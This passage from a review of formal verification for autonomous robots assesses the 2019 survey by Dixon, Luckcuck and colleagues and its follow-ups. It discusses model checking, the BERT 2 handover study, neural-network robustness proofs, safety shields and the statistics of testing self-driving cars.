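Other researchers proposed checking models while the system is running. Many values that are unknown at design time, such as which parts have failed, are known by then, so the model checker has fewer possibilities to explore. This reduces the state explosion problem, but the robot has to finish the check before it needs the answer. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote that "vastly more work needs to materialize" on the safety of reconfigurable systems.

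### Machine learning and human behaviour

Dixon and colleagues discussed machine learning as a challenge in only one sentence. They called learning systems "notoriously difficult to formally verify", observed that robots were using them more, and cited two papers from 2017 as signs of progress. That is very little for a survey of machines that use AI. The difficulty of verifying learning systems also affects the case for rational agents. If an agent relies on a neural network to detect from a camera image whether the road is clear, a proof about the agent's decisions doesn't cover whether the network was right.

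Dixon and colleagues excluded detailed models of human behaviour because they considered these beyond the capabilities of formal methods. Some of the papers they surveyed included people in simpler ways. Two represented the human operator as another agent, and one of the Care-O-bot studies used data from a person who had lived in the robot house for several days. Data from one person over a few days can make a model more realistic, but it can't establish how other people will behave.

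### Why developers don't use formal methods more

Luckcuck and colleagues reported that many robot developers resist formal methods because they see them as a complicated extra step that delays the product without adding value. Their evidence is thin. They cited a 2016 paper on swarm robotics and a 1997 paper on formal methods in general, and didn't ask developers themselves. They also acknowledged that some industrial projects had used formal methods successfully.

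Developers who wanted to try formal methods had little help in choosing one. There were no standard guidelines for balancing a language's expressiveness against the difficulty of analysing it. The survey includes a table that matches published case studies with the methods used on them, which helps developers whose robots resemble one of the examples. It leaves a more detailed analysis to future work.

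The variety of tools is a further obstacle. The core papers used eight named model checkers, not counting those that check programs or agents directly, and a model written for one often won't work in another. Some of this variety is useful because certain tools handle time and others handle probability, but a team that wants to check both may have to describe the same robot twice and make sure the descriptions agree.

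Another challenge is the step from a formal model to the program that runs on the robot, which Luckcuck and colleagues called the "last link". A proof about a model guarantees nothing about a program that implements the model incorrectly. The survey found few projects that generated runnable code from a specification, and in those it was often unclear how the code related to the original model. AJPF avoids this problem, but only for the part of the robot's software written in an agent language.

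Researchers also shared few of their models, programs and realistic case studies. Many published examples suited one method, so they gave little indication of how well that method would work on robots its inventors hadn't chosen.

### The remedies the authors proposed

Luckcuck and colleagues wanted a common framework for translating between formal languages, or at least for relating them. They also called for more research on integrated formal methods, because they believed no single language could capture every aspect of a robot. Finally, they wanted translations from model to code to have a formal basis.

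To make the tools easier to use, Dixon and colleagues suggested an "Integrated Verification Environment". Programmers already use development environments that combine an editor, a debugger and other tools in one application. The proposed environment would let developers use several formal languages in one application, which would pass each model to the right tool.

In RoboChart, a notation the survey discusses, engineers draw a robot's behaviour as a diagram. The accompanying software translates the diagram into a process algebra and generates basic checks, such as one for deadlock. But to write more specific checks, an engineer needs some skill with the process algebra, which many software engineers don't have.

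A shared application would make formal methods easier to try and to combine. Engineers would still have to decide which properties matter and whether the model resembles the robot.

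## How the survey has been used, repeated and tested since 2019

Later researchers have used the survey as a list of challenges, a guide to methods and a set of papers to check their own searches against. Much of this use is by its own authors. All five took part in a June 2024 workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands. In the workshop report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) again divide the challenges into external and internal ones, citing the survey. They updated the internal challenges, which began with agents in 2019 and now begin with the choice between symbolic AI, which uses explicit statements and rules, and sub-symbolic AI such as machine learning, which usually scales better but is harder to verify.

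Luckcuck's position paper *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) turned the survey into practical advice. It describes four approaches from the survey and five "recipes" for verifying parts of an autonomous system, which are based on both the survey and work on nuclear robots. Luckcuck considered the robot's surroundings the biggest external challenge and checking its high-level decisions the most important internal one. He recommends symbolic AI for those decisions and machine learning for tasks like recognising objects, in a design that stops mistakes by the machine-learning components from spreading.

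Luckcuck also repeated the survey's overstatement that a simulation had failed to reproduce only one of 33 field bugs.

Outside the group, Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz (2022) used the survey's papers to check and refine the search for *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a review of 195 papers. They too found that researchers mostly use temporal logics to describe properties, and state machines or transition systems to describe systems. This supports the 2019 result, but less strongly than a completely separate search would have. They also found that PRISM and Uppaal were the most widely used model checkers, which fits the suspicion that AJPF's place in the core set owed a lot to the Liverpool group.

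Araujo and colleagues found very little evidence that the methods worked in industry. Among papers on general robotics with quantitative models, 23% applied existing model checkers to small case studies and 30% were theoretical. These findings would do little to persuade developers who doubt that formal methods are worth the effort.

Other papers cite the survey, such as *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), but a citation alone shows only that the authors knew of the survey.

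### Criticism, and work that merely came later

Nobody seems to have criticised the survey's findings directly. Araujo and colleagues pointed out that it omits simulation and non-exhaustive testing, but that was a deliberate choice of scope. They also contrasted their own use of research questions with the survey's focus on "the literature review itself", which is a little unfair, since the survey also has three research questions.

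Dixon's group verifies a robot's decisions and leaves out low-level control. The work of the roboticist Félix Ingrand suggests different priorities. In *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (2013), Bensalem, de Silva, Ingrand and a fourth author used the BIP framework to build verification into the lowest layer of a robot's software. They ran the result on a real robot and found it practical, although it slowed execution. The survey covers BIP, so it didn't overlook this kind of work.

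Ingrand has continued in this direction. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) cites two of Ingrand's tools from 2024: ProSkill, a formal language for robot skills, and BT2Fiacre, which translates behaviour trees, a common way of organising a robot's actions.

Luckcuck and colleagues stated that their 2018 argument for integrated formal methods drew on the survey, then a preprint. The workshop series Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems, which held its third edition in October 2021 and had an eighth due in November 2026, has a looser link to the survey. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, a 2025 follow-up survey by Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, traced the new subfield to observations in the 2019 survey and related work. Farrell and Luckcuck co-wrote both surveys and help to run the workshops, so this claim is well informed but not independent.

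*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), has no documented link to the 2019 survey. It covers some of the same problems, and Dennis and Fisher are among its nine authors, but its 12 references don't include the survey.

### Handing over a table leg

Dixon cited the survey in the 2020 talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots*. The talk's main example of combining methods came from an earlier paper, *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), by Webster, Western and colleagues, including Dixon. They studied BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table.

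The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person should then look at the leg and pull gently. The robot decides whether to let go from three yes-or-no sensor readings:

```
release ⇔ (gaze_ok ∧ pressure_ok ∧ location_ok)
```

Gaze means that the person is looking at the leg, pressure means that they are taking its weight, and location means that their hand is on it. If any reading is still "no" when time runs out, the robot keeps holding the leg. The sensors are sometimes wrong, so the robot can follow this rule correctly and still fail to hand over the leg.

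Webster and colleagues checked the task in three ways. They first built a formal model with clocks and probabilities and checked it with PRISM. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, with 60% as an alternative threshold. They then ran the robot's real code in a simulator with a simulated person, using the formal model to generate some of the tests. Finally, ten people each did ten handovers with the real robot.

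Dixon reported that each later step revealed something the earlier ones had missed. In simulation, the gripper sometimes failed and the robot dropped the leg, which the formal model hadn't allowed for. In the experiments, the pressure and location sensors sometimes reported a problem when the person had done everything correctly. Neither the formal model nor the simulator had included these false alarms.

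The researchers used what they had learned to correct their models until the three methods agreed. The final agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because models that include the observed gripper and sensor failures ought to match the experiments on those points. The earlier disagreements are better evidence for the approach, because they exposed faults that formal verification alone had missed. The experiments could still have missed rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of handovers has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in 100 attempts.

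Trials with people can also answer questions the other methods can't. Dixon described one in the Hertfordshire robot house, where 40 people did tasks with a robot that either worked properly or seemed faulty. Faults affected how reliable people thought the robot was, but didn't seem to affect whether they followed its instructions. That depended more on the task, especially whether the task's effects were irreversible. The 2019 survey mostly discussed how to win people's trust, but Dixon's list of open challenges also included people trusting robots too much.

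### The survey repeated on a larger scale

The 2025 follow-up, in which Dixon was not involved, covers papers from 2007 to 2024, including the years the original covered. Azaiez and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar, and reported 20,764 results. This total seems to be four too high, since their other figures imply 20,760. They removed 919 duplicates and used keyword filters to reduce the rest to 428 papers. Further checks by the researchers reduced these to 404, then 292 and finally 181.

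| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime monitoring | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Plan synthesis | 17 |
| Control synthesis | 15 |
| Formal specification | 6 |
| Combined methods | 31 |

Synthesis means automatically generating a plan or controller from a formal specification, so that the result satisfies the specification by construction. A paper can appear in several rows. Azaiez and colleagues report that 136 papers used a single approach and 31 used a combination, but they don't explain the remaining 14.

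Model checking appears in 72% of the papers surveyed by Azaiez and colleagues, compared with about half of the core set in 2019. This difference does not show that model checking had become more dominant. Azaiez and colleagues warned that comparing the two surveys is "not straightforward", because their search used broader terms and more sources. They also searched by name for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, and acknowledged that this may have favoured those three over other approaches. Their search included the phrase "formal synthesis", which the 2019 search did not, so the apparent rise of synthesis may also be due to the choice of search terms.

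Azaiez and colleagues left out Springer's database because it didn't suit their search and export methods. Springer papers could be included only through Google Scholar, where their export tool stopped at 999 results. This could have excluded a lot of relevant work, since Springer publishes many formal methods proceedings and the volume containing the Care-O-bot fridge paper.

The categories also changed. The 2019 survey counted probabilistic temporal logic as temporal logic, while the follow-up lists them separately, with 90 papers under temporal logic and 21 under probabilistic temporal logic. The follow-up also required a robot to be able to move around its environment, which seems to exclude BERT 2.

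The reported rise in combined methods, from 13% to 17%, is particularly weak evidence of change. The earlier figure represents eight of 63 papers, and three more would have raised it to 17%. The definitions also differ, since the 2019 category included combinations of a formal method with a less formal one.

Trends within the follow-up are more informative because they come from a single search. The number of papers on runtime monitoring rose substantially from 2013, and theorem proving became more common in recent years. But these are yearly counts rather than shares of all papers, so some of the growth may be due to the field growing.

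### Joining the methods together

The survey's authors had wanted better ways to combine formal methods, and they have since worked on one themselves. In the 2020 talk, Dixon described a scheme that gives each component of a robot a contract. For a component *N* with input *i* and output *o*, the contract has the form:

```
∀i, o · A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o)
```

A is what the component assumes about its input and G is what it guarantees about its output. For example, the component that chooses a rover's route might assume that every plan it receives includes the goal, and guarantee that it picks the shortest plan. Each component's assumptions should follow from the guarantees of the one before it. Engineers can then check each component with whatever method suits it. They might use testing, for example, for a vision system whose inner workings they can't inspect.

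This is a sensible way to divide the work, and the tools don't all have to read each other's models. However, if only tests support the vision system's guarantee, the conclusion about the whole rover is no stronger than those tests. Farrell and colleagues listed as an open question how engineers should combine results that deserve different levels of confidence.

One of their case studies, on a robot that grasps space debris, shows how far integration has come. The robot already existed when the verification began. The researchers formalised 20 requirements, proved some properties with the program verifier Dafny and monitored others while the robot ran. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. In tests on physical hardware, some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the real equipment, so the reality gap remained.

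Workshop participants discussing other remedies in 2024 expected shared benchmark case studies within ten years, tools that work together in 10 to 20 years, and broad acceptance by regulators in more than 20. Dixon and her colleagues had called for the first two in the 2019 survey. Recent progress in AI could well shorten the technical timelines.

### Robots that learn

The 2019 survey had one sentence on machine learning. Azaiez and colleagues devoted one of their three research questions to the topic and found 31 papers that applied formal methods to a robot with at least one machine-learned component. The number of such papers per year has risen since 2018, but it had reached only six by 2024. These papers used control synthesis more than the other papers they reviewed, but otherwise used a similar mix of methods.

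There has been more progress on neural networks considered separately from robots. An annual competition compares tools for verifying them, and Farrell and colleagues describe several families of techniques. A typical property is that small changes to an image *x* don't change how the network classifies it:

```
∀x′ · ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x′) = class(x)
```

Here *ε* sets how large a change counts as small. Proving this property doesn't show that the original classification was right, and the proof doesn't cover larger differences, such as a pedestrian carrying an umbrella when the training data contained few umbrellas. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a car that classifies a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus as a pedestrian crossing the road. They also note that some errors matter more than others. For example, mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is much less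 dangerous than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

Another option is to restrict what a system that learns by trial and error can do. A "shield" enforces safety rules, written in temporal logic, both during training and in use. Nobody then needs to understand the learned part, but someone still has to produce a correct and useful model of the surroundings.

AI agents can now also operate robots directly. *OpenRUA* (2026) includes written instructions for such an agent to "verify" every action. The agent sends a command, reads the relevant sensor again, compares the result with what it intended, and corrects itself or continues. After closing the gripper, for instance, it checks the gap between the fingers and the contact force, then lifts the object and looks at a new camera image.

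This is closer to runtime monitoring than to proof, and it has no formal specification. It should work well for mistakes the robot can undo, such as closing its gripper on air, but it is much less useful for those it can't, such as spilling a hot drink on someone.

### What easier tools leave to people

Dixon and her colleagues suggested in the survey that researchers used theorem proving less because its tools are hard to master. Some tools reduce the need for expertise by hiding the logic. With FRET, which Luckcuck recommended in 2020, an engineer writes requirements in restricted English and the software translates them into temporal logic. Dixon described a similar idea for the Care-O-bot, whose users can create new behaviours. Existing behaviours might prevent a new one from ever running, so the interface checks for conflicts and warns the user. In a trial, people found the version with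 these checks significantly more useful for understanding and resolving conflicts, and they didn't need a technical background.

But easier tools don't supply a model of the robot's environment. The proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground robot avoids obstacles needed some human guidance. Even if software could complete the proof without that guidance, someone would still have to decide what to assume about how obstacles move and how well the brakes work.

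Leahy and colleagues considered this kind of uncertainty one of the two main difficulties of verifying autonomous systems, because designers can't model hazards they haven't thought of. Monitoring only partly solves the problem, since a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened but can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether.

Developers could try to avoid modelling the environment by measuring how often accidents happen. Leahy and colleagues gave the example of a requirement for less than one accident per million hours of driving. If accidents happen at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the cars meet this requirement takes about three million hours of driving without an accident, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would need just over a year, during which they would be on public roads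 unverified.
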